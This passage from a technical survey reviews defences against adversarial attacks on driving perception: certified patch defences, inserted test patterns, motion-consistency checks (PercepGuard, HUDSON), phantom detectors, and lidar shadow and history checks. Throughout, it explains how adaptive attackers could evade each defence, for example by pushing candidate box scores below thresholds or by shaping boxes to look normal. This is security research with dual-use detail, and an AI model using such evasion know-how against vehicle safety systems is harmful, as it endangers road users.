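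The comparison of DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker used the same object detector, YOLOR, for both methods and a square patch that covers 1% of the image. Because DetectorGuard ignores an object's class, the comparison also included a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores it.

| Dataset | Method | Certified, far | Certified, near | Certified, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
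| VOC | ObjectSeeker, any class | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, right class | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any class | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, right class | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker covers about twice as many objects on VOC and three to six times as many on COCO. Its AP on clean images is about one percentage point below that of YOLOR alone. Guaranteeing the right class lowers certified recall by about three points, because an object detector given only part of a motorbike may classify it as a bicycle.

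The last column is the most important, because an attacker who can put the patch anywhere will put it over the object, the worst position for the defender. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall for all positions together equals the figure for patches over the object. ObjectSeeker therefore offers a guarantee for fewer than one object in five against someone who wears a patch or sticks one on a road sign. The higher figures apply when the attacker can't reach the object, as with a poster beside the road. For such patches, certified recall barely changes when the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image.

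The guarantee also allows boxes that are far too large. A "person" box around the entire image would satisfy it, although a car could not use that box to locate the person. A stricter version of ObjectSeeker requires an IoU of more than 0.5 between the box and the true box. It works only for far patches, for which it covers 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

ObjectSeeker's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since it runs the object detector 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard gives better guarantees when the system is limited to less than about 20 times the computation of the object detector alone. Using fewer lines makes ObjectSeeker faster but leaves fewer masks that fit closely around the patch. The runs are independent, so several graphics cards can share them. Eight cards made ObjectSeeker 6.6 times faster, and with further optimisation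 it reached 25 frames per second on VOC. Xiang and colleagues also suggest running it on only some of the frames, or on recorded video, where speed matters less.

### Test patterns that the defender adds

Some attack detectors look for evidence of an attack by adding their own pattern to the image. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) developed two such patterns, called the canary and the woodpecker. Neither requires changing the object detector.

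Both rely on the fact that a hiding attack usually lowers an object's score but leaves its candidate box inside the model. The method collects the boxes that score above 0.05 but below the detection threshold, merges those that overlap, and places its test patterns on or next to them.

The canary is a small picture, about 60 pixels wide for YOLOv2, of something the camera would rarely record, such as a zebra. Feng and colleagues adjust its pixels with the same kind of optimisation that attackers use. They lower the object detector's error on the canary in clean images and raise it in images with an adversarial patch nearby, so that the detector finds the canary in an ordinary scene but misses it close to a patch. If any canary is missing from the new output, the system raises an alarm.

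The woodpecker starts as random pixels, which are optimised into a pattern that counteracts the adversarial patch, so that the detector finds the hidden object again. The system compares the detector's output with and without the woodpecker, and raises an alarm if a new object of interest appears when the woodpecker is added. The same comparison also checks for miscategorisation. If a patch makes the detector label a person as a dog, and the label "person" returns when the woodpecker is in the image, the system treats the image as attacked.

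Feng and colleagues tested the patterns on more than ten thousand images, with four attacks and five object detectors, including Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8. They computed the patterns using only one of the attacks, so the other three were unseen. They report that the defence detected attacks well, raised few false alarms, added about 0.1 seconds per image, and matched or outperformed earlier defences in most settings.

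This method has no proof of security, so it has to be judged by how well it withstands adaptive attacks. Its main protection is randomness. For each image, the system can choose among several animals and five positions around each candidate box, so an attacker who has all the patterns still doesn't know which one will appear where. In a test with 688 images, attackers who knew the defence could not bypass it completely, even when the choice of patterns was restricted, but it may still have failed often. An attacker can also optimise a patch over many random patterns, as ShapeShifter does over many views of a sign.

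Checking more video frames raises the chance of catching a patch, but also the chance of a false alarm. If the system picks a new pattern for every frame and a patch evades 90% of the patterns, the patch's chance of evading detection for 25 frames in a row is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. With a 1% false alarm rate per frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in 25 frames is 22%. Both figures assume that the frames are independent.

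An attacker could also avoid the check by pushing the score of every candidate box for the pedestrian below the threshold of 0.05. If the method finds no candidate boxes, it treats the image as clean and adds no patterns. Pushing scores below 0.05 takes a stronger attack than pushing them just below the detection threshold, but an attacker who knows the defence could compute a patch to try to do this.

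### Small objects, several patches and false objects

Certified recall is low partly because many objects in the test images are tiny. About 47% of COCO objects and 10% of VOC objects cover less than 1% of the image, so a patch of that size can block them from view. No defence that uses only the image could find an object that the patch covers completely.

For a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide falls below 1% of the image at a distance of about 10 metres. Assuming a patch that fills 1% of the image overstates the threat at longer distances, however. At 20 metres, a square patch would have to be 1.8 metres wide to fill that area, whereas a 40-centimetre print on a shirt would span only 17 pixels. But when Xiang and Mittal reduced the patch from 32 to 8 pixels across, DetectorGuard's certified recall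 for patches over the object rose by only 2.8 percentage points, because the objects were still too small for the classifier.

Xiang and Mittal argue that missing a large, nearby object is more dangerous than missing a distant one, and DetectorGuard does better on large objects. On VOC, its guarantee covered about 60% of dogs against patches near the object. A car that stores the signs it has detected needs to detect each sign only once, but if the guarantee applies only when the sign is already close, that may be too late to brake.

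The proofs also mainly cover a single patch. ObjectSeeker can handle two patches by masking with every pair of masks, but the number of masked copies grows quickly. With two patches of 0.5% each, Xiang and colleagues certified 51.7% of objects on VOC for far patches and 5.1% for patches over the object. They tried only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, on 200 images, so these figures are estimates, not full proofs. Neither guarantee covers perturbations of the whole image, such as TOG, because no mask removes them and they change every feature.

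In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, both certified defences performed worse than the best uncertified ones, but adding a second patch lowered the certified defences' AP by less than one percentage point, compared with about three points for NutNet and two for NAPGuard.

ObjectSeeker's certified recall still appears to be the best published for object detection, four years later. Its highest figures for boxes of the right class on VOC are 68.0% for far patches, 55.2% for near ones and 22.5% for patches over the object, all with a transformer-based network in place of YOLOR. On COCO, the YOLOR figures in the table are the highest. Newer certified work has concentrated on image classifiers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which also uses masks and guarantees an alarm for every harmful patched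 version of the images it certifies. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, HiCert can certify an image even if the classifier gets it wrong or gives its masked copies different labels. Differing labels also reduce ObjectSeeker's certified recall when it has to guarantee the class, so the idea might carry over to object detection, although HiCert certifies a single label per image, not a list of boxes.

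Neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker guarantees anything against appearing attacks, and both give the attacker new opportunities. Clipping limits how far a patch can lower the objectness map, but not how far it can raise it. An attacker could design a patch that sets off DetectorGuard's alarm whenever it is in view, which may be all the attacker wants if the car hands control back to the driver after an alarm. ObjectSeeker adds surviving boxes from 120 masked copies to its output, so a patch that creates a false car in any of them may put that car on the final list, even if the unmasked image would not have produced it. ObjectSeeker requires higher confidence for boxes from masked copies, which makes this attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

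Xiang and Mittal suggest an extension to remove false objects. A robust classifier reclassifies the contents of each reported box, and the system deletes any box classified as background. This should work when the patch is outside the false box or fills only a small part of it. If the patch fills most of the box, the classifier may also classify it as an object. They consider this acceptable because the box at least shows where the patch is, but a car that responds to the box would still brake unnecessarily.

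## Checking whether an object's label fits its motion

A miscategorisation attack changes an object's label but not its size, shape or motion. A van labelled "person" still fills a wide box and still travels at 50 km/h. A single image shows the box's shape, but video also shows how the box moves and grows from frame to frame. An attack detector can use video to test wrong labels that fit the scene, which context checks on single images tend to accept.

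In driving software, a tracker already follows each object through the video by matching its boxes in successive frames and joining them into a track. The software usually works out the track and the label separately, so an attack can cause a mismatch between them.

### PercepGuard: inferring the class from the boxes

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built an attack detector called PercepGuard that looks for this disagreement. It describes each box by four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. It passes them, frame by frame, to a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything it has received so far:

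gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁)

Here bᵢ is the box in frame i, g is the summary and R is the calculation that updates it. A final layer turns g into a confidence for each class, and c′ is the class with the highest confidence. Once the track reaches a minimum length, PercepGuard raises an alarm whenever c′ differs from the label c that the object detector reports. The network receives no pixels, so the check works with any detector and does not depend on how the attacker caused the wrong label.

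Suppose a car drives at 36 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 3 metres to the right of the camera's path, and an attack makes the object detector label the pedestrian "car". The camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1000 pixels wide. It takes five frames per second, so the car travels 2 metres between frames. The boxes in the table follow from this geometry for a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, but the confidence scores are invented.

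| Frame | Distance ahead | Box centre, from left edge | Width × height | "Person" | "Car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 630 | 22 × 74 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 18 m | 644 | 24 × 82 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 16 m | 662 | 27 × 92 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 14 m | 686 | 31 × 105 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 12 m | 717 | 36 × 123 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

If PercepGuard is set to require at least five frames, it compares "person" with the reported "car" at frame 5 and raises an alarm. A car driving ahead at the same speed would have stayed near the centre at a constant size. A parked car in the pedestrian's place would have drifted to the right and grown as the pedestrian did, but its box would have been wider than it was tall. The network needs both the shape of the box and its movement.

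### Detection rates and false alarms

Man and colleagues trained and tested PercepGuard on the bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks in BDD100K, a collection of 40-second driving videos from the United States. On clean videos, the network's label was wrong for 5% of tracks. The collection has about 130,000 objects in 1,600 videos, or 81 per video, so if the 5% rate held for all of them, PercepGuard would raise about four false alarms every 40 seconds. Man and colleagues recommend that an alarm warn the planning software of an anomaly instead of telling it to ignore the object.

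The attacks made YOLOv3 label cars as people by adding patches to the videos. The ordinary attack was designed only to produce the wrong label. The adaptive attack also changed the bounding boxes so that PercepGuard's network would output "person". The images were 416 pixels wide.

| Patch width | Cars mislabelled, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | Cars mislabelled, adaptive | Recall, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
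| 20 pixels | 83% | 99.6% | 73% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 89% | 100% | 80% | 90.3% |
| 60 pixels | 93% | 100% | 88% | 85.7% |

A larger patch gives the attacker more control over the box, and a 60-pixel patch is big enough to cover the back of most cars in the collection. In another test, the attacker could change more than half of the pixels, everything except the sky, as if using a very powerful projector. Recall then fell to 42%.

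The only independent test on driving videos gave a weaker result. Feng and colleagues compared PercepGuard with their inserted patterns, using 147 sequences they made from BDD100K in which YOLOv3 labelled cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78. A recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 5% would give 0.97 with equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences. Feng and colleagues say the sequences were difficult to make, and the two teams' attacks may have differed.

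### Adding the vehicle's own speed

The adaptive attack works because the boxes show only how an object moves relative to the camera. When a car with a camera follows another car at 48 km/h, the box around the car in front hardly moves. If the attacker makes this box tall and narrow, the track looks like that of a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary car. But no pedestrian can stay ahead of a car moving at 48 km/h, so checking the camera car's speed exposes the attack.

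Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two more inputs, the car's own velocity and its velocity relative to the object. They tested this version in the driving simulator CARLA, where they had the speed data they needed. With the largest patch and an adaptive attacker, recall was 99.4%. It fell to 97.9% when the attacker could also falsify the relative velocity from the lidar, to 85.3% when the attacker could falsify the car's own speed instead, and to 72.7% when the attacker could falsify both. The car's own speed matters more because the network can already estimate relative velocity from the changing size of the box.

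Man and colleagues credit the added speeds for the rise from 85.7% to 99.4%, but the 85.7% comes from real videos with five classes and the 99.4% from simulated videos with three (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs). They did not test the box-only version on the simulated videos, so the effect of the speeds alone is unknown. The false positive rate was also higher in the simulator, at 8%.

They then tested the attack with real vehicles in a car park and on a campus street. They displayed images on a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a pickup truck, or projected them onto the truck from the car behind, and filmed with a dashboard camera. Some videos used photographs of people or stop signs, and others used computed patches. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the monitor showed a person while both vehicles were moving at about 3 km/h, a plausible walking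 speed.

In some ways this setting is harder for the attacker than pasted patches, because the boxes became unstable and difficult to control. But the monitor only had room for a patch 20 pixels wide, a size that PercepGuard had nearly always detected in the digital tests as well. Man and colleagues estimate that a 60-pixel patch would need a 120-inch display. They had also trained this version of PercepGuard in the simulator. When they tested a simulator-trained network on BDD100K, without the speeds, it flagged 17% of clean tracks, so the 96% recall on the road may have come with a false alarm rate far above the reported 5%.

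### Labels that motion cannot separate

PercepGuard can detect a wrong label only if the two classes move differently or have boxes of different shapes. It could not detect a swap between stop signs and speed limit signs, which appear to move alike and also have similar surroundings. In the simulator tests, all traffic signs were a single class. Man and colleagues argue that broad categories are enough for safety because cars, buses and trucks behave alike and pose similar dangers, but broad categories are not enough for road signs.

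A hidden object has no box or label, so PercepGuard cannot check it. It can catch some appearing attacks. The photographs of stop signs on the monitor made YOLOv3 report signs that did not exist, and PercepGuard flagged all of them because a stop sign should not move with the traffic. A false stop sign on a roadside poster would stay still like a real one, so its motion would fit its label.

### Comparing a frame with its neighbours

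AdvIT, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2019, instead checks video for sudden changes in the model's output that movement in the scene does not explain. It estimates the optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved between two frames. It then shifts the pixels of the earlier frames accordingly to predict the current one, runs the model on the predicted and the actual frame, and compares the outputs.

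Suppose an attacker perturbs only frame 100 of a video so that the object detector misses a pedestrian. AdvIT predicts frame 100 from clean frames, and the detector still finds the pedestrian in the predicted frame. AdvIT flags frame 100 because the detector's outputs for the two versions differ. Since AdvIT compares complete outputs, it could in principle also reveal a changed label or a false object.

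Now suppose the pedestrian wears a printed patch that hides them in every frame. The patch moves with the pedestrian, so shifting the earlier pixels also puts it in the right place in the predicted frame. The detector misses the pedestrian in both versions, so the lists match. Man and colleagues make this criticism of AdvIT, which they describe as restricted to perturbations with a small pixel limit. A printed attack can still flicker as the distance and light change, as ShapeShifter's stop signs did, but a more reliable attack would give AdvIT less to detect. PercepGuard does not have this weakness, because it tests whether the label is plausible for the track, even if the label never changes.

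### FlyTrap: controlling the shape of the box

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked drones that follow a person. Such a drone uses a single-object tracker, a model that receives a picture of its target at the start and then draws a box around that target in each new frame. The drone stays at a constant distance by moving to keep the box the same size. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies closer, as if the person were moving away, until someone can catch it with a net gun or knock it down.

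Xie and colleagues ran the network that Man and colleagues had released on the boxes from the last ten frames, and counted an alarm whenever its answer was not "pedestrian". They then adapted the attack so that the shrunken box kept the proportions of a person. These are the alarm rates for four trackers:

| Tracker | No attack | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 2.6% | 78.0% | 2.2% |
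| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 0.0% | 41.2% | 4.9% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 0.0% | 55.2% | 0.0% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 0.0% | 68.2% | 4.2% |
| Average | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |

Adapting the attack lowered its success rate by no more than two percentage points on any tracker and raised it on two.

Xie and colleagues compare the 2.8% with the 99% recall reported for PercepGuard on earlier attacks, but the two figures come from different tasks. In their own test, adaptation lowered the alarm rate from 60.7% to 2.8%. They also ran PercepGuard's network outside its intended setting, on video from drones instead of cars and without the vehicle's speed.

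More importantly, FlyTrap moves and shrinks the box of a real person, so it is not a miscategorisation, hiding or appearing attack. "Pedestrian" is both the true class and the one PercepGuard expects, so the attacker only has to make the person's track look like that of a smaller or more distant person. Passing off a car as a person is harder, because the attacker has to give the car's track the shape and movement of a pedestrian's. The 2.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often PercepGuard would catch an adaptive miscategorisation attack. The closest evidence for that is still the 85.7% measured by PercepGuard's own designers.

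The result confirms a weakness that the projector test had suggested. An attacker with enough control over the boxes can make them look normal to a check that uses only boxes. The vehicle's own speed comes from a different sensor, but FlyTrap did not test whether it would have helped.

Checks that use additional visual evidence also have problems. Xie and colleagues adapted one that tests whether the positions of a person's body parts stay consistent over time. It raised an alarm in 52% of cases under the adapted attack, but in 66% when the person held an ordinary umbrella. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of evidence to detect miscategorisation. According to Xie and colleagues, these include an object's three-dimensional shape, texture, behaviour and interactions with other objects. Xie and colleagues expect that an attacker could imitate these too, but they did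 not test this.

### Language models that read successive frames

*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) presents HUDSON, a system that gives this task to a general language model, whereas PercepGuard learns one kind of regularity from tracks. HUDSON writes a description of several successive frames, using the label, position and speed of every tracked object, along with the car's own speed, the lane, the weather and the type of road. It then prompts the language model to look for three kinds of inconsistency: objects that do not belong on that type of road, positions that do not match an object's speed, and labels or objects that change or vanish suddenly. The model then chooses a driving action, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

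Song and colleagues tested HUDSON in CARLA on scenes with four clean frames followed by three attacked ones. The table gives the results with GPT-4. A decision counted as safe if it avoided both a collision and an unnecessary stop.

| Attack | Change | Detected | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscategorisation | stop sign to speed limit sign, stop sign to vehicle, or vehicle to stop sign | 100% | 100% |
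| Hiding | vehicle, stop sign or pedestrian removed | 100% | 100% |
| Appearing | vehicle added | 97% | 100% |
| Appearing | stop sign added | 90% | 13% |
| Appearing | pedestrian added | 72% | 77% |

Over all 3,300 test cases, including attacks that shifted boxes, GPT-4 detected 83%. Two smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3, detected 74% and 64%. All three language models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

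HUDSON is the only one of these systems with separate results for all three attacks, and it caught the swap from a stop sign to a speed limit sign, which PercepGuard cannot detect. But the test design made this much easier. The language model received four frames with a stop sign and then three with a speed limit sign, and its prompt included a warning about labels that change. Song and colleagues assume that no attack begins before the system has started, so clean frames are always available. If a sticker makes the object detector misread a sign from the moment it comes into view, no frame contains the correct label. Similarly, if an attack hides a pedestrian from the start, there is no disappearance to detect. The 100% results therefore apply to attacks that start after the object detector has already recognised the object.

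Detecting a false stop sign does not determine what the car should do next. GPT-4 flagged the sign as having appeared too suddenly in 90% of cases, but its decision was usually still to stop, since ignoring a real stop sign would be dangerous.

### AD²: three cameras and two frames

Some driving systems turn camera images directly into steering and braking, without producing a list of objects for PercepGuard or HUDSON to check. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) designed an attack detector for such systems that uses only the images. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views and condenses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer module compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. The detector then classifies the input as a clean scene or one of three known attacks.

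Of these attacks, only the one that adds "ghost" objects to the image belongs to the three types covered here. It is a digital appearing attack that changes each pixel by at most 4 or 8 brightness steps. Of the other two, one blurs the image by disturbing the camera's stabiliser with sound waves, and the other adds coloured stripes through electromagnetic interference. In CARLA, the attacks lowered the driving scores of two undefended systems by up to 99%, and disturbing only some of the frames still caused severe failures.

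Sahu and colleagues report that AD² detected these attacks better than existing methods and with less computation. It was trained on examples of the same three attacks, so the results don't show whether it would detect a new one, such as a printed patch that hides a pedestrian or changes the label of a sign. They accept that stronger adaptive attacks exist but suggest that such attacks may take too much computation to run against a moving car. This reasoning does not apply to printed patterns, which the attacker can compute weeks in advance.

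### How long an alarm takes

A check on video has to collect frames before it can respond, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

| Check | Attacks tested | Frames before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | miscategorisation, and false people and stop signs on a monitor | about five frames of the object's track |
| HUDSON | all three | decision at the third attacked frame, after four clean ones |
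| AD² | false objects, blur and interference | two frames, 0.05 seconds apart |

Man and colleagues put PercepGuard's delay at 0.17 seconds, which is five frames at 30 frames per second. But they found five frames sufficient in videos with only five frames per second, where five frames cover about a second. A car at 48 km/h travels roughly 2 metres in 0.17 seconds and 13 metres in one second. An object's box barely moves in 0.17 seconds, and Man and colleagues did not test whether five frames so close together contain enough movement to identify the class.

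The delay also depends on when the attack begins. PercepGuard counts frames from the start of the track, so if the object detector labels a car correctly for two seconds and then switches to "person", PercepGuard can raise an alarm at the first wrong label. If the label is wrong from the start, PercepGuard does not check it during the first four frames. HUDSON's delay includes the language model's response time as well as the time needed to collect frames, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be too slow for urgent decisions.

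Waiting for more frames can reduce false alarms. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes raising an alarm only when an anomaly lasts longer than the number of frames for which the tracker keeps an object that the object detector has lost. A shorter hiding attack does no harm, because a hidden pedestrian stays on the tracker's list. If the attack lasts longer, however, the alarm comes only after the tracker has dropped the pedestrian. Keeping lost objects on the list doesn't protect against miscategorisation or appearing attacks, because the car can react to a wrong label or a false object as soon as the tracker accepts it.

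## Testing whether a reported object is really there

A defender can inspect the place where the detector reports an object, so an appearing attack has to fake more than a label. A real car has depth, a surface of metal and glass, and lighting that matches the rest of the street. It casts a shadow, looked smaller and further away in earlier frames, and reflects signals from other sensors, such as radar. Context checks use little of this evidence, and SCEME did poorly when a digitally added object did not overlap a real one.

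### GhostBusters: four networks and a combiner

Some false objects are depthless images that someone projects onto a surface or shows on a screen. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) call these images phantoms in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system). When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla Model X braked from 29 km/h to 23 km/h. A stop sign shown for half a second in an advert on a roadside screen made the car stop in the middle of the road, and in another test 125 milliseconds were enough.

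A phantom, like a printed photograph of a stop sign, contains no computed pattern that a patch search could find. The object detector reports a stop sign because the picture has the shape, edges and colours of one.

GhostBusters, the defence that Nassi's team proposed, uses only the camera to decide whether a reported road sign is real. It crops the sign and its surroundings from the image and prepares a different input for each of four small networks.

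| Network | Input | Typical sign of a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | the surroundings, with the sign blanked out | a place where signs do not stand, such as the middle of the road |
| Surface | the sign in full colour | bricks or leaves that show through |
| Light | the highest of the three colour values at each pixel | more light than a real sign reflects |
| Depth | the optical flow between frames | a sign that moves with the surface behind it |

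The depth network works because nearby things shift more between frames than distant ones when the car moves. A sign on a pole therefore shifts relative to the building behind it, which a sign projected onto the building does not.

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the decision. It receives the values from an inner layer of each of the four networks instead of their verdicts, so it has the details behind them. If a sign stands in a plausible place but is far too bright, the combiner can still reject it.

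The real signs in the training data came from night drives through a city, and the phantoms came from projections onto nine surfaces. In tests, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms without a false alarm, while a single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. GhostBusters took 1.2 milliseconds per sign. With seven different sign detectors, it reduced the attack's average success rate from about 90% to below 1%.

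The absence of false alarms should be treated with some caution because the team chose the threshold to achieve it. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, finding no false alarms would be consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 0.06%.

The team also tested the networks alone and in smaller groups. Adding a network usually helped, and all four together did best. In 90% of the images, at least one network disagreed with the others. Depth may add little to the average score, since Nassi and colleagues report that the context, light and surface networks together gave a ROC-AUC of 0.99 without it.

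The full group was more accurate than the individual networks by an average of more than 50% against eight white-box attacks. These seem to have been general-purpose attacks, which are a weaker test than attacks designed for GhostBusters. In a physical attack, though, the projector controls only the image's pixels and has little influence on how the surface moves past the car.

### Shadows in lidar data

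Lidar tests depth more directly. The sensor times the reflections of its laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, and a separate detector finds objects in this cloud. Attackers can create a false object by firing their own pulses at the sensor, and published attacks have progressed from 10 false points to 200.

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, check the space behind each reported object. A solid object blocks the pulses, so this space should contain no points. For a sensor at height H and an object of height h whose far side is at distance d, the length of the shadow on the ground is

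l = d × h / (H − h)

If the sensor is 2 metres high and the far side of a 1.5-metre-tall car is 8 metres away, the car's shadow is 8 × 1.5/(2 − 1.5) = 24 metres long.

Real shadows contain a few stray points, mostly from imprecise boundaries and taller objects behind. Shadow-Catcher therefore gives more weight to points close to the object and the centre line of the shadow. It averages the weights and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. With one possible setting of the weights, a point on the centre line directly behind the object scores 1, a point halfway along and halfway to the edge scores 0.2, and a point in a far corner scores 0. Shadow-Catcher raises an alarm if the average is above 0.2.

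Hau's team inserted 600 false cars, pedestrians and cyclists into lidar scans from KITTI, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. The check caught 94% of them and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. A sample of 120 scans averaged five objects per scan, so if the errors were independent, about 30% of clean scans would have at least one false alarm.

An attacker can also exploit the check by placing false points in a real object's shadow, so that the car dismisses the object as fake. A single well-placed point can trigger the alarm. Shadow-Catcher therefore adds a step that looks for dense clusters of points. Returns from the road behind a false object fill its shadow and form such clusters, which a few injected points rarely do. Hau and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need at least 200 points to make a typical real shadow look false.

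The method is reliable only up to about 10 metres. The sensor keeps the strongest return on each ray, so a false point also erases the real one behind it. An area of road 2 metres square returns 859 points on average at 5 to 10 metres, but only 196 at 15 to 20 metres. At that distance, 200 false points can erase all the real points in the area and produce a convincing shadow.

Shadows can also expose hidden objects. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) works backwards from empty regions to the obstacles that caused them.

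### Objects without a history

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) tests whether an object's position is consistent with earlier frames. Its method, 3D-TC2, gives the previous 20 lidar frames to a network that predicts the current scene as a grid seen from above, with a class for each cell. It then places the object detector's boxes on this grid. If most cells under a "car" box have a different predicted class, such as "background", it raises an alarm.

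They inserted one false object into each of 362 frames and tested two lidar object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. The table shows how often 3D-TC2 caught the false objects that the detector reported as real.

| False object | PointPillars | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

You and colleagues also report a recall of about 91% for cars. They define recall as how well the check identifies both false and real objects, so this figure is different from the 98% of attacks caught. They do not give a separate false positive rate.

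The 95% for cyclists is less impressive than it looks. On clean frames, the prediction network labelled fewer than 10% of the cells under real cyclists' boxes as "bike", so a majority vote would probably flag many real cyclists too.

The system runs at 41 frames per second with PointPillars, which takes 16 milliseconds per frame. Using SECOND instead, which takes 50 milliseconds, would limit the system to about 18 frames per second.

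Every false object in the test existed for a single frame. An attacker who keeps one in place for longer gives it a history, a case You's team left for later work. A real object, such as a child who steps out from behind a parked van, can also lack a history.

### What carries over to cameras

The history test transfers most easily, and HUDSON already applies the same idea to lists of tracked objects.

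The shadow test does not transfer directly to cameras, because a lidar shadow is a region without measurements, while a camera records a brightness for every pixel. A camera-based test can use shadows cast by the sun or street lamps, but these change with the weather and the time of day. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026), a benchmark that does not involve attacks, uses images with missing shadows, wrong reflections and floating objects. It warns that a model could detect a missing shadow from traces of the image editing without learning anything about light.

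A camera has to estimate depth, either from movement or with a trained network, and an attacker can interfere with the estimate. The attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover to shift an object's estimated distance.

### A printed stop sign

These checks work well on a car projected onto a road but much less well on a printed sign. Stop signs and posters are both flat, so an attacker can pass a depth check by fixing a poster to a pole at the usual height.

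The table compares three false stop signs. It follows from how the checks work, as nobody has tested all three with the same system.

| Evidence | Projected onto a wall | Photograph on a board of its own, on a pole | Photograph inside a large advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | moves with the wall | moves like a real sign | moves with the advert |
| Surface | wall may show through | smooth | smooth |
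| Light | often too bright | reflects daylight | reflects daylight |
| Lidar | only the wall | flat board of the right size | only the advert |
| History | may appear suddenly | approaches normally | approaches normally |

The sign on its own board passes the check in every row. The sign inside the advert fails the depth check, because a real sign usually stands in front of its background. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes this kind of attack, in which an attacker breaks into a printing house's network and embeds a road sign in an advert so subtly that neither the staff nor drivers notice it.

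Unlike a photograph of a stop sign, the poster that Zhao and colleagues made does not look like a stop sign to a person. A surface check might reject it for that reason, but GhostBusters was trained on projections at night, and its designers report no test on computed posters. Late detection is another clue. The poster works poorly from far away in bright sun, so on a straight road the object detector might first report a "stop sign" at a distance where it should already have been reporting a real one for some time. However, a real sign can also appear late if a lorry was blocking it.

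Lidar records reflectivity as well as distance, which could help distinguish a real road sign from one printed on paper. Road signs have a coating, absent from ordinary paper, that reflects light straight back to its source. None of the studies here tests this method, and an attacker could buy reflective sheeting to imitate the coating.

### Recent checks that use only the camera

There is little recent evidence on false objects compared with the work on hiding, which includes certified defences and the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. AD² covers one digital appearing attack.

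*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the output of an object detector with that of an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two detections, one from each model, match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the object detector's detections that have a match and the corresponding fraction for the segmentation model.

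They attacked 1,000 driving photographs with whole-image perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps. The best pairs of models reached a ROC-AUC of 0.999, and all 30 pairs exceeded 0.85. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures. The attack fooled both models in such a pair but made them report different false objects. An adaptive attack that was also designed to make the two models report the same objects lowered the ROC-AUC only to 0.95.

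These attacks removed real objects and added false ones in the same image, and the results do not separate the two effects. The score is much less sensitive to a single false object. Suppose both models find the stop sign, car and pedestrian in the road scene, and an attack adds one false car to the object detector's list. Three of its four entries match, as do all three from the segmentation model, so the score is

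2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit note that a threshold as high as 0.75 would cause false alarms, but the false car passes at any lower threshold. A defender could instead raise an alarm for each unmatched object, but this would cause more false alarms because the two models also disagree on clean images. A photograph of a stop sign would probably pass either version of the test, because both models would report it.

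### When the camera and the lidar disagree

A camera–lidar cross-check projects the lidar points onto the image and examines those that fall inside each reported box. A car should produce a cluster of points at one distance, with a plausible size. If the points inside the box come from the road surface, there is no car.

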